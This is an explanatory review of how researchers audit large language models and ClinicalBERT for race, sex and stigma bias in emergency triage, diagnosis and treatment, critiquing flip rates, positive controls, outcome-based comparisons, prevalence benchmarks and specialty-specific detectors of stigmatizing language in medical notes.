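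Labels also seem to matter more when the case is unclear. McCalla and colleagues gave ten models 1,152 descriptions of patients with eating problems. Half were textbook cases of anorexia, and the models diagnosed anorexia in almost all of them, whoever the patient was. The other half were deliberately ambiguous, and there the models diagnosed major depression in 71% of Latine patients, 62% of Black patients and 25% of white patients, although the clinical text was identical. An audit that used only textbook cases would have missed these differences.

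That study used fairly old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays. All three models changed their recommendations when the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, but on scales such as urgency and prognosis, the average shifts were less than 6% of one step. The differences between models were far larger. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so they describe the result as sensitivity to demographic cues, not clinical bias. These results don't establish that newer models are less biased in general, because reading a dental X-ray may leave less room for stereotypes than diagnosing an ambiguous psychiatric case.

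### EQUITRIAGE: five models and 374,275 answers

Young and Matthews tested five models under four sets of instructions. The baseline prompt asked only for an ESI level, a second asked the model to reason step by step, and a third told it to ignore demographics. The fourth, called "blind", used the baseline instructions but removed the patient's name, age and gender. The table shows some of the results. The net differences are calculated from the other two baseline figures, and a positive number means the model rated women less urgent on balance.

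| Model | Baseline flip rate | Directional ratio (95% interval) | Net difference | Flip rate, step by step | Flip rate, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | +4.4% | 57.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | +1.7% | 11.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | +0.5% | 46.9% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | −0.5% | 46.9% | 13.5% |
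| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | −1.8% | 63.9% | 63.5% |

DeepSeek has the clearest bias. When its answers for a pair differed, it rated the woman less urgent more than twice as often as the man. Young and Matthews also class Gemini as biased against women and describe Nemotron's tilt against men as weak, but the net differences for those two models are almost the same size. Nemotron's ratio is close to 1 only because its answers differ for so many pairs.

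The net difference also helps when comparing studies. Young and Matthews say the bias they found is "substantially larger" than in a French study, where a model gave women less urgent scores about 2.1% more often than men with identical presentations. But they are comparing ratios with a difference in rates. If the French figure is in percentage points, it falls between the net differences for Gemini and DeepSeek.

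The bias was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.83. This is worrying because research has long shown that emergency departments under-triage women with heart problems. But the models' bias doesn't fully match the human pattern. Among people hospitalized with heart attacks, the gap in death rates between women and men is widest for younger women, whereas Gemini's ratio was higher for patients aged 65 or over (2.13) than for those aged 18 to 44 (0.91).

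Race made a difference too, even though both patients in each pair were the same race. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.79 for Hispanic patients and 1.92 for Black patients.

These ratios compare the two versions with each other, not with a correct answer. When DeepSeek rates a woman as less urgent than an otherwise identical man, it may have underestimated her urgency or overestimated his. Sex is also medically relevant to some complaints, so the two versions may not always deserve the same answer. The results show only that the model treats women as less urgent than men with the same recorded facts, although the usual term, "under-triage", implies that the women's ratings are too low.

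#### A biased model that looks well calibrated

Young and Matthews also checked calibration, meaning whether an ESI level from the model meant the same thing for women and men. For each level, they compared the shares of women and men whom the hospital later admitted. DeepSeek did as well as any model on this test. Of the patients it placed at level 2, the hospital admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men, and the largest gap at any level was 1.3 percentage points. DeepSeek also had the strongest bias against women of any model, but a hospital that checked only calibration would have approved it.

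The two results are compatible because a model can move a small share of women down a level without much changing the admission rate at each level. But the calibration test may also have been too easy to pass. The paper's description suggests that the test included the swapped twins as well as the original patients. If so, nearly every patient counted once as a woman and once as a man, with the same outcome both times. Almost any model that usually gave both twins the same answer would then show a small gap. A better test would use only the original patients.

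#### Instructions that made things worse

Asking a model to reason step by step, which might help it focus on the clinical facts, has had mixed results. In the radiology audit described earlier, racial gaps were no longer significant with this kind of prompt. In EQUITRIAGE, this kind of prompt reduced agreement with the nurses' triage levels for all five models and raised the flip rate for four of them.

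Gemini was the exception on flip rate, but only because its answers had become useless. It placed 93% of patients at level 1, the most urgent, and its agreement with the nurses fell from 0.598 to 0.006, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Young and Matthews suggest that a model asked to list risk factors treats each one as a reason to rate the patient as more urgent. That is plausible, but a fault in the software that extracts the level from a long answer could also cause such a collapse, so the explanation needs checking against the answers.

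Telling the models to ignore demographics had mixed results. Gemini's directional ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of accuracy, while DeepSeek's barely changed. The flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. In the *Nature Medicine* study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF. A hospital can't assume that a fairness instruction that works for one model will work for another.

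### Positive controls

A model that gives every patient level 3 will have a flip rate of zero, which is falsely reassuring. To rule this out, an auditor can run a positive control by adding facts that should change the answer and checking that they do.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, used positive controls in an audit of pediatric triage. They took 352 real cases, added one phrase at a time about details such as race, insurance or housing, and recorded whether the model's ESI level changed. In the prompt, they instructed the models to ignore this kind of information. Google's MedGemma-27B-IT, a model built for medicine, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B still each changed their answers 41% of the time. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 16% of the time, and a version the researchers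 fine-tuned on triage cases did so 5% of the time.

The fine-tuned model might simply have learned to ignore anything added to the end of a case. So the researchers added clinical facts in the same position:

| Added fact | Original Qwen2.5-7B: moved to a more urgent level | Fine-tuned version: moved to a more urgent level |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure on arrival | 86% | 100% |
| Blue skin, needs help breathing | 95% | 100% |
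| New confusion | 78% | 89% |
| Severe pain, inconsolable | 64% | 90% |
| Likely to need tests, fluids and medication | 36% | 39% |

The fine-tuned model responded to the clinical facts more reliably than the original did, so its ratings were not stable simply because it responded little to any change. (The last row is low for both models because needing several resources should change the level only of patients rated 4 or 5.) Most of these facts are dramatic, though, and a model could respond to a seizure but miss a subtler warning sign. A stronger control would also include facts that should move a patient by just one level.

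Aljohani and colleagues ran the positive controls on only the two Qwen models. Another medical model, MedLLaMA2-7B, also looked stable, keeping its original answer in 89% of the tests that added race or language. Without a positive control, we cannot tell whether it was fair or unresponsive.

Their audit also shows why the choice of baseline matters. Adding that a child had stable housing, which should be irrelevant, led the original Qwen model to lower the urgency in 18% of cases. Adding that the child was homeless or had unstable housing mostly raised it. An auditor who compared only the second phrase with the unmodified case would miss the effect of the first. Saravi and colleagues found a similar effect with dental X-rays, where a form that listed race and sex as "not stated" produced different answers from one that left those fields out. The safest approach is therefore to compare the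 descriptions with each other as well as with a case that leaves them out.

### Looking at word probabilities

An auditor can also change only the patient's description when testing encoder models such as ClinicalBERT, which predict missing words instead of writing answers. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* uses 98 sentences based on real hospital notes, such as one about a patient who became [blank] when staff tried to reposition them. The audit inserts a description of the patient, such as "Black female", and measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate word for the blank.

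For a word w, a sentence S and a description D, the score is the difference in log probability from the same sentence about a white man, D₀:

Score = log P(w | S, D) − log P(w | S, D₀)

A score above zero means the description made the word more likely. For example, if the probability of "agitated" rises from 2% to 4%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

ClinicalBERT was less likely to predict "agitated" for Black patients than for white men, but more likely to predict it for Hispanic and Asian men. It was also less likely to predict that Black patients had "requested" or "agreed" to something. The paper interprets this as a tendency to portray Black patients as passive. Some other results are harder to read as harmful. For example, the model was less likely to predict "refused", a word that often makes a patient sound difficult, for Black women.

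The paper's main conclusion is that the model mostly creates these biases rather than just learning them from the notes. For instance, "refused" appeared about twice as often in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women. The paper reports that 21 of 32 significant findings ran against the pattern in the notes.

There are good reasons to doubt this conclusion. The tables list only 17 significant findings, and the paper reports that all of them survived a correction for multiple testing. But two have p-values of 0.050, which could survive it only if every comparison in the analysis was significant. The word counts also seem to come from very little text. The rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which implies a sample of about 2,100 words.

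Even a sound result from a fill-in-the-blank test would not directly show how a model affects patient care. Changing the patient's description may shift the word the model predicts without affecting how it classifies notes after fine-tuning. Word probabilities can suggest where to look for bias, but an auditor still needs to test the model's decisions.

### Labels, names and proxies

The audits so far mostly state the patient's group outright, but real records often reveal it less directly. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) compares psychiatric cases in which the patient's race was absent, implied or stated. According to Saravi and colleagues' summary, the four models' diagnoses stayed largely accurate, but the models proposed worse treatment when the case stated the patient's race.

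A name is one of the commonest indirect cues. The main EQUITRIAGE test changed both the name and the stated gender, so Young and Matthews repeated it on two models with each change made separately:

| What changed | Gemini-3-Flash: flip rate and ratio | DeepSeek-V3.1: flip rate and ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 11.7%, 1.34 | 12.0%, 2.15 |
| Gender only | 19.2%, 1.00 | 11.0%, 1.57 |
| Name only (same gender) | 18.5%, 0.82 | 9.9%, 1.02 |

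For DeepSeek, the stated gender was enough to produce the bias, and a matching name seems to have strengthened it. Gemini's bias against women appeared only when the stated gender and the name changed together, so Young and Matthews conclude that Gemini works differently. But they ran Gemini's separate tests through a different online service from its main test and compared answers across the two services. Its flip rate was close to 19% whatever they changed, which suggests that the switch of service caused many of the flips. The DeepSeek results don't have this problem.

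The obvious remedy is to hide the cues from the model, as the blind prompt did. This cut Gemini's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5% with little loss of accuracy, but Nemotron's rose from 43.8% to 63.5%. Nemotron's flips under the blind prompt can't be evidence of gender bias, because the two versions of each case are identical once the name, age, gender and pronouns are removed. They must come from the model giving different answers to the same input, so much of its original flip rate was probably instability too.

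DeepSeek's results support the same point, because its total number of flips revealed almost nothing about its bias. Blinding hardly changed the flip rate, but the directional ratio fell from 2.15 to exactly 1.00, the value expected if only random variation remained.

Young and Matthews also tried removing the name and gender while keeping the age. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, and they infer that age accounts for the rest of its bias. The evidence for this is weak, because the two patients in a pair are always the same age, so age can't explain why a model treats them differently once everything else matches. The 1.25 also comes from comparing each blinded case with its original rather than comparing the two patients in a pair.

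Blinding removes details such as age and sex, which often matter to a diagnosis. It also leaves in place any other detail that is more common in one group than in another. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such details with GPT-4o-mini on 220 emergency visits. Each detail had a favorable and an unfavorable version, such as having private insurance or being uninsured. For about three quarters of the details, the two versions led to significantly different average ESI levels. Some details moved the model's ratings in the same direction whether the wording was favorable or not, so mentioning the subject may have been enough to change the rating.

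Some of these pairs differ in more than a social detail. In one pair, the first patient recognizes the symptoms promptly and comes by private car, while the second comes by ambulance after a delay in finding transport. A delay in treatment can be a good reason for more urgency. Young and Matthews cite Zhang as showing that bias can survive blinding, but Zhang's prompts included each patient's race, gender and age, so the experiment didn't test blinding.

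In the same hospital's records, Zhang found that white patients were more likely than Black patients with the same ESI level to arrive by ambulance, and GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. Removing race from the records would not remove this advantage for white patients. A swap test on race would not detect it either, because both versions of the record would mention the ambulance. An auditor would have to vary the means of arrival, or go back to comparing error rates between groups of real patients.

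## The case for judging answers against what happened to patients

A counterfactual pair can show that a model rates a woman's case as less urgent than an otherwise identical man's, but not which rating is wrong. Some auditors therefore argue that a changed answer is harmful only if it is worse, and that judging this requires information from outside the model. For a triage decision, that information can be what later happened to the patient. When the audit concerns which groups a model associates with a disease, it can be how common the disease is in each group.

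Suppose a model rates a patient as more urgent after an auditor adds that the patient is homeless. A flip rate counts this change against the model, even if the patient went on to develop sepsis and the more urgent rating was therefore better.

### Pairs of patients, one of whom got worse

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center published an audit of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they took emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients whose conditions had looked about equally severe at first, but only one of whom later deteriorated. The researchers asked three open models which patient in each pair to see first. Given only neutral clinical information, each model was right well over half the time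 in picking the patient who would deteriorate.

The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, counts 18 kinds of detail and 221,556 comparisons. Call the patient who deteriorated D and the other patient S. A harmful reprioritization occurs when the model chooses D from the original summaries but S once D's summary contains the extra detail:

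Harmful reprioritization rate = comparisons in which the choice moves from D to S / all comparisons

The rate is a share of all pairs, including those the model got wrong to begin with. If a model first chose correctly in 70% of pairs, a rate of 9.4% would mean that the detail overturned about 13% of its correct choices. Random variation inflates this rate, as it does a flip rate, so it is more informative to subtract the pairs that moved the right way. If 94 of 1,000 pairs moved the wrong way and 30 moved the right way, the net harm would be 64 pairs, or 6.4%.

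Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful reprioritization in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Jarrett stresses that the results varied by model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also identifies age and substance use as harmful details. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harm.

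The result for race shows only that stating a patient's race did not reliably lower that patient's place in the queue. Like a swap test, the experiment would not detect any effect of race that works through other details, such as arrival by ambulance.

The outcomes also don't show whether a model is wrong to lower a patient's priority because of a particular detail. The researchers added the details themselves, so they had no connection with what happened to the patients. Any detail that lowers a patient's priority will cause harmful changes when added to D's summary, even if it is a real sign of lower risk. Adding the same detail to S's summary would make the model look better. To know whether a model is wrong to give frequent visitors lower priority, an auditor needs to know whether real frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill.

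The available evidence suggests that frequent emergency department users are not a low-risk group, but it doesn't establish how risky each visit is. In *Frequent Users of Hospital Emergency Departments in Korea Characterized by Claims Data*, 11.6% of frequent users died, compared with 3.5% of occasional ones. The frequent users were also 12 years older on average, and these are deaths per person, whereas triage concerns a single visit. *Association between mood disorders and frequent emergency department use* puts the usual threshold for frequent use at four visits a year. Spread over four or more visits, an 11.6% risk is less than 3% per visit, which may be no higher than an occasional visitor's. The same paper notes that people with depression or anxiety are more likely to need hospital care for non-psychiatric illness, which is a reason not to give patients lower priority because of their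 psychiatric history.

Jarrett's team also compared neutral and stigmatizing descriptions of similar patients. The stigmatizing version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the published examples differ in substance as well as tone. One pairs a patient who has several chronic conditions with a patient who has made 17 visits in a year. Another pairs someone on maintenance treatment for opioid addiction with someone who injected heroin that day. Heroin use that day is medically relevant and should probably make a triage nurse more worried about overdose and infection. A model that responds by lowering the patient's priority is making a serious mistake, but the mistake may have little to do with tone.

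### Stigmatizing language without outcomes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, isolated wording more carefully, but with invented patients. They wrote neutral notes about four patients, with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (a chronic pain condition that no laboratory test can confirm). They then replaced up to 21 phrases in each note with ones that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. "Reports" might become "claims", for example, and a missed appointment might become a "no-show". Vital signs and test results stayed the same. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment options for each patient, and the researchers scored the choices from 0 to 100:

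| Patient | Option scoring 0 | Option scoring 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease, severe pain | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | 4 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid |
| Obesity, knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan and referral to a surgeon |
| Cirrhosis, swollen legs | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also treat the swelling in hospital and refer for transplant evaluation |
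| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer pregabalin and complete forms for workplace adjustments |

The two middle options scored 50. All nine models recommended less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single sentence changed the answers significantly, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Language expressing doubt affected treatment more than language expressing blame or contempt, and the fibromyalgia patient's care was reduced the most. Huang and colleagues also varied the patients' names, ages, sexes and races, but these had far less influence than the wording.

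For each patient, the researchers told the worst-affected model to reason at greater length, which reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

The experiment can't show that the patients would have been worse off, because they are fictional and have no outcomes to check. The scoring assumes that more care is better, which is debatable for some of these choices. The sickle cell patient already takes large doses of opioids at home, which is a reason to give him a large dose in hospital. But he is asleep when the second note begins, and although he wakes easily, that is a reason for caution. An MRI scan for knee pain may lead to useful treatment or to an unnecessary operation.

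Some of the rewrites also change the facts. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient sometimes needs more oxycodone than prescribed, while in the stigmatizing one he frequently overuses it and runs out early. A doctor might reasonably respond to that difference.

Even so, changing "reports" to "claims" shouldn't change anyone's treatment, whichever treatment is right, and a shift in the same direction across nine models is hard to dismiss. Jarrett's results give more reason to think that such shifts hurt real patients. A stronger test would combine the two designs by slightly changing the tone, but not the facts, of records from patients whose outcomes are known.

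### Comparing a model with the true frequency of a disease

Auditors can't use outcomes to judge a patient the model has invented, as it might for a medical school exercise. They can instead ask the model for many such patients and compare them with the people who actually have the disease. Demographic parity would be the wrong target here too. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) calls instead for comparisons with clinically informed distributions.

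*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes the largest set of cases. Joshua Docking and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 vignettes of American patients, 1,000 per model for each of 18 conditions. For each condition and group, they calculated:

Misrepresentation = share of generated patients in the group − share of real US patients in the group

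If 60% of the HIV patients a model generates are Black, compared with 40% of real ones, the misrepresentation is +20 percentage points. Across the 18 conditions, the median for Black patients was +44 points for o3-mini and +31 for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study using the same method found +15 for GPT-4. o3-mini misrepresented at least one racial group by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 16. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

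Part of this may come from how the researchers prompted the models. A model that writes one case at a time may describe the most typical patient each time. If 60% of people with a disease are women, such a model will write only about women and score +40, even if it has learned the right percentage. This fits the finding that both models exaggerated whichever sex was in the majority.

It fits the results for race less well, because the models also overrepresented Black patients in conditions such as high blood pressure, where most American patients are not Black. Here the models may have confused a higher risk with a larger share. Suppose a group makes up 13% of the population and its members are twice as likely as everyone else to have a disease. They will still be only about 23% of the patients:

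(0.13 × 2) / (0.13 × 2 + 0.87) = 0.23

In a sample of 20 vignettes, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning often described a disease as more common in some group but never included prevalence figures, which is consistent with this explanation.

A skewed set of invented patients could teach students to expect sickness in the wrong people. But it doesn't show that the same model would misdiagnose a real patient when given the patient's symptoms, and Docking and colleagues say that researchers still need to test this. The published figures can also be biased, like any other reference standard, if doctors overlook a disease more often in one group.

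### When a patient's sex is medically informative

Disease frequency is harder to handle when it affects a decision about a particular patient. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) warns that requiring equal results across groups can make a model ignore relevant clinical features. But a model that uses these features may give some patients worse care.

In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same description of a two-week headache that painkillers did not relieve, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Only the patient's age and sex changed. Each model answered 30 times for each patient, and the table shows how often it recommended the emergency room.

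| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. A tumor or a blood clot can cause this, but so can idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), in which doctors find no underlying cause. IIH mainly affects women of childbearing age, especially those with obesity. It is not usually life-threatening, though it can permanently damage sight. Wong argues that the models attributed the symptoms to IIH in young women and therefore recommended an ordinary appointment, but still counted a tumor as a possible cause in men.

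This explanation is plausible and would account for the gap disappearing at 65, but it can't explain the gap fully. Claude diagnosed IIH in 26 of its 30 answers about the 38-year-old woman and still recommended the emergency room every time. GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed IIH only slightly more often for the 25-year-old woman (20 answers) than for the man (16), yet it recommended the emergency room twice for her and 20 times for him. Asking the models for an urgency level without a diagnosis would show how much of the gap depends on the diagnosis.

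#### The argument that the inference is sound

Sex and age do help predict the cause of papilledema, a swelling of the optic nerve that results from raised pressure in the skull. In *Etiology of Papilledema in Patients in the Eye Clinic Setting*, Crum, Kilgore and colleagues (2020) studied people with the condition in one Minnesota county. Among those with no known cause at first, 42 were women aged 15 to 45 with obesity and no signs of damage to a specific part of the brain, the typical profile for idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH). Of these, 40 (95%) had IIH. Of the 19 patients who did not fit the profile, seven (37%) had something else, such as a tumor or a clot. Crum and colleagues conclude that everyone with papilledema needs a brain scan, but that it may be less urgent for patients with the typical profile unless their sight is at risk.

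On this view, a model that referred men and women to the emergency room equally often would fail to account for evidence. It would either refer many women unnecessarily or delay care for some men with tumors.

#### The reply that urgency should follow the worst plausible cause

Wong replies that triage should depend on whether the patient might have a condition that can't wait, not on which diagnosis is most likely. These symptoms need prompt investigation in either sex.

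More recent figures from emergency patients support this. Knoche, Guelsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroimaging outcomes in suspected papilledema*, reviewed 225 adults in Berlin and confirmed papilledema in 124. Their breakdown by sex implies that about 25% of the women and 59% of the men with confirmed papilledema had a cause other than IIH. The risk of another cause was considerably lower for women, but still large. Knoche and colleagues also found that symptoms alone were not enough to decide who needed a scan.

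A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let p be the probability of a dangerous cause, L the harm from missing it and C the cost of an unnecessary emergency visit. Sending the patient is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

If a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 2%, and the men and women in Berlin are both far above it. The threshold rises to 33% if a miss is three times as bad, and then only the men should go. Sex should therefore change the decision only when the threshold falls between the two groups' risks. Both sides can agree that sex is informative and still disagree about the threshold.

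A low threshold seems right for tumors and clots, and the damage IIH itself can do to a patient's sight lowers it further. *Idiopathic intracranial hypertension*, a consensus guideline, calls for an MRI within 24 hours, along with a scan of the brain's veins to rule out a clot. So even a correct guess of IIH doesn't justify a routine appointment. Crum and colleagues' less urgent advice assumes that someone has examined the patient's eyes and knows the patient's weight, but the models had neither the exam findings nor the weight.

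Still, Wong's results don't show that every such patient belongs in an emergency room. The risks above are for people with confirmed papilledema, and they would be lower among people who have only described their symptoms. Only one of the 225 Berlin patients needed urgent surgery, and Knoche and colleagues think an MRI within 24 to 48 hours may be safe for stable patients. In some of their "doctor appointment" answers for women, the models also recommended urgent evaluation, which the three answer options couldn't capture. Wong acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether the men's rate or the women's is closer to correct.

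Triage also has to account for how common each disease is, although Wong's call to separate urgency from diagnosis might suggest otherwise. For the 65-year-olds, the models considered temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. That possibility is a good reason for urgency at 65, but the disease is very unlikely at 25. Deciding which causes are plausible requires knowing who gets them.

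An outcome-based audit would take real patients with these symptoms, establish what each one had, and count the dangerous cases the model would have sent to an ordinary appointment. The Berlin figures allow a rough estimate. Among 100 women and 100 men with papilledema, about 25 women and 59 men would have a cause other than IIH. At Claude's referral rates for 25-year-olds, the model would send about 23 of those women and two of those men to an ordinary appointment, so women would make up most of the missed cases despite their lower risk.

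### When outcomes depend on care

An outcome is a less subjective standard than a nurse's triage level, but clinicians influence outcomes too. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups will deteriorate unless someone treats them quickly. Clinicians treat 60 patients in time in group A and 30 in group B. The records then show 40 deteriorations in group A and 70 in group B. A model that escalates all 200 patients is right every time, but an auditor who relies on the records will count 60 false positives in group A and 30 in group B.

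Neglect can also make patients look sicker on arrival than they were. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* suggests that stigma in medical records may be one of several routes to worse outcomes for mothers and babies. If a patient deteriorates because staff didn't take her seriously, her outcome reflects her treatment as well as her original condition. A model that gave her high priority will then look more accurate than it was.

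Some measures of need depend even more directly on what clinicians do. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, discusses an audit of nurses' triage in 5.3 million visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments. The auditors judged each ESI level by what the visit ultimately required, and found that nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. Under-triage was about 19% more common among Black patients than among white patients. If the auditors inferred what a visit required from the care the patient got, the true gap could be larger. A Black patient whose doctors ordered too few tests would seem to have needed few, so under-triage would look correct.

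Death is a less ambiguous outcome than a test order or a transfer to intensive care, both of which depend on a clinician's decision. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) uses death in hospital as its main outcome and unexpected transfer to intensive care within 24 hours as its second. It sensibly limits the models to information from the first hour, which excludes clues from later treatment, but treatment still affects which patients die.

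Many harms never appear in these outcomes. A patient with sickle cell disease who spends six hours in severe pain because a model discounted his reports of pain may survive without entering intensive care. An audit based on deterioration would count his case as a success, whereas Huang and colleagues' method could at least detect that the wording had kept him from getting a stronger painkiller.

### Rare outcomes and large samples

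Serious misses are uncommon, so comparing them across groups takes a lot of patients. If the under-triage rate were 3.3% in one group and 19% higher, or about 3.9%, in another, an auditor would need nearly 14,000 visits from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The Kaiser audit had more than enough visits, but a single hospital may not get that many from a small minority group in several years.

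Projections of the benefits of AI triage involve similarly small numbers. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, estimate that it might prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits while adding 45 to 120 false alarms. If a group accounts for a tenth of the visits and benefits equally, that is one to four patients, too few for a hospital to tell whether the group had benefited less than others. Ashour and El-Banna describe the review's findings on equity as projections that depend on assumptions rather than observed results.

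Jarrett's pairs avoid much of this difficulty because every pair includes someone who deteriorated. However, the 9.4% rate among these selected pairs doesn't measure how often a model would cause harm in practice, because most pairs of patients in an ordinary waiting room include nobody who is about to deteriorate.

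## The case for testing each specialty separately, because words change meaning

The reference standard for a tool that flags stigmatizing language in medical records is a reader's opinion of the wording, because no later outcome shows whether a phrase was demeaning. That opinion can depend on which department wrote the note, so Landi and colleagues argue that developers should fine-tune and test such a tool in the specialty where clinicians will use it.

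One of their examples is the word "difficult". An obstetric note read "Pediatrics was in attendance due to a difficult extraction", meaning that the baby was hard to deliver. Clinicians labelled this use neutral. In a note from MIMIC-IV, the writer called a patient "a difficult historian given underlying history of severe alcohol abuse". In medical jargon a historian is whoever gives the patient's history, so the writer was complaining about the patient's account, and the clinicians labelled the phrase stigmatizing. A detector trained on "difficult" only in delivery notes may treat the word as harmless and miss stigmatizing uses elsewhere. The opposite mistake, flagging a difficult delivery, would make users trust the tool less.

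### Two kinds of semantic shift

Semantic shift is a change in what a word conveys from one specialty, hospital or period to another. The term covers two problems. Let w be the word, c the rest of the passage, s the specialty and Y the label a reader gives.

In a shift of use, the word tends to appear in different contexts:

P(c | w, s = a) ≠ P(c | w, s = b)

Obstetricians often write about difficult deliveries and emergency physicians about difficult patients, but they would probably agree on what each phrase means. A detector fine-tuned on notes from enough specialties could learn both uses of "difficult".

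In a shift of judgement, readers label the same passage differently depending on where it comes from:

P(Y | w, c, s = a) ≠ P(Y | w, c, s = b)

Psychiatrists routinely record a patient's appearance, so "appropriately dressed" is an ordinary finding in a psychiatric examination. In a note about a sprained ankle, the same phrase might seem gratuitous. Training a detector on more varied text cannot solve this problem unless the detector is also given the note's specialty.

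An auditor could distinguish the two by showing annotators identical passages and changing only the stated specialty. Landi and colleagues didn't run that test, and their "difficult" example looks like a shift in use.

### How the obstetric experiment worked

Landi and colleagues started with a list of 62 terms that earlier researchers had called stigmatizing or "privileging" (flattering to the patient). Four people with clinical training rated how stigmatizing or privileging each term was, and the researchers kept the 55 with the clearest ratings. The raters agreed more often about which terms were stigmatizing (80%) than about which were privileging (48%).

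The researchers then searched 225,103 notes from deliveries at Mount Sinai hospitals in New York for the 55 terms, cut out a short passage around each match, and drew 1,015 passages at random. Only 42 of the terms appeared in the obstetric notes. For comparison, the researchers drew five passages per term from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, 275 in all.

Three clinicians labelled the passages as stigmatizing, privileging or neutral. The neutral label covered terms that described someone other than the patient or no one at all, as well as standard template text. All three clinicians labelled the same 100 obstetric passages to measure their agreement, and the agreement coefficient was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

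That check included no MIMIC-IV passages, and the published examples from MIMIC-IV are not entirely consistent. The clinicians labelled "argumentative" as neutral when a patient's wife had described him that way, but they labelled "unwilling" as stigmatizing when a patient's daughter had reported that he was unwilling to eat or get out of bed.

The fine-tuned models did better than the prompted ones, but the prompt also made a large difference. Llama 3.3 had a macro F1 of 0.34 when simply asked to classify an obstetric passage. Naming the word to be judged raised this to 0.78, and adding optimized instructions and examples raised it to 0.84. Pretraining on clinical text mattered much less. With the same fine-tuning, an ordinary BERT model scored 0.946 and GatorTron, which was pretrained on clinical text, scored 0.957.

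### A harder test as well as a different specialty

The table shows the macro F1 of the best GatorTron version from each training set, with 95% intervals that the researchers obtained by repeatedly resampling the test passages.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on obstetric passages | Tested on MIMIC-IV passages |
|---|---|---|
| Obstetric passages | 0.957 (0.925 to 0.984) | 0.660 (0.595 to 0.721) |
| MIMIC-IV passages | 0.714 (0.684 to 0.746) | 0.803 (0.648 to 0.914) |

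Landi and colleagues report that the obstetric detector's score fell by 44% on MIMIC-IV, while the MIMIC-IV detector's fell by only 11% on obstetric notes. The second figure is right, but the first should be about 31%:

(0.957 − 0.660) / 0.957 = 0.31

Dividing by the lower score gives 45%, so the two published percentages may have been worked out on different bases.

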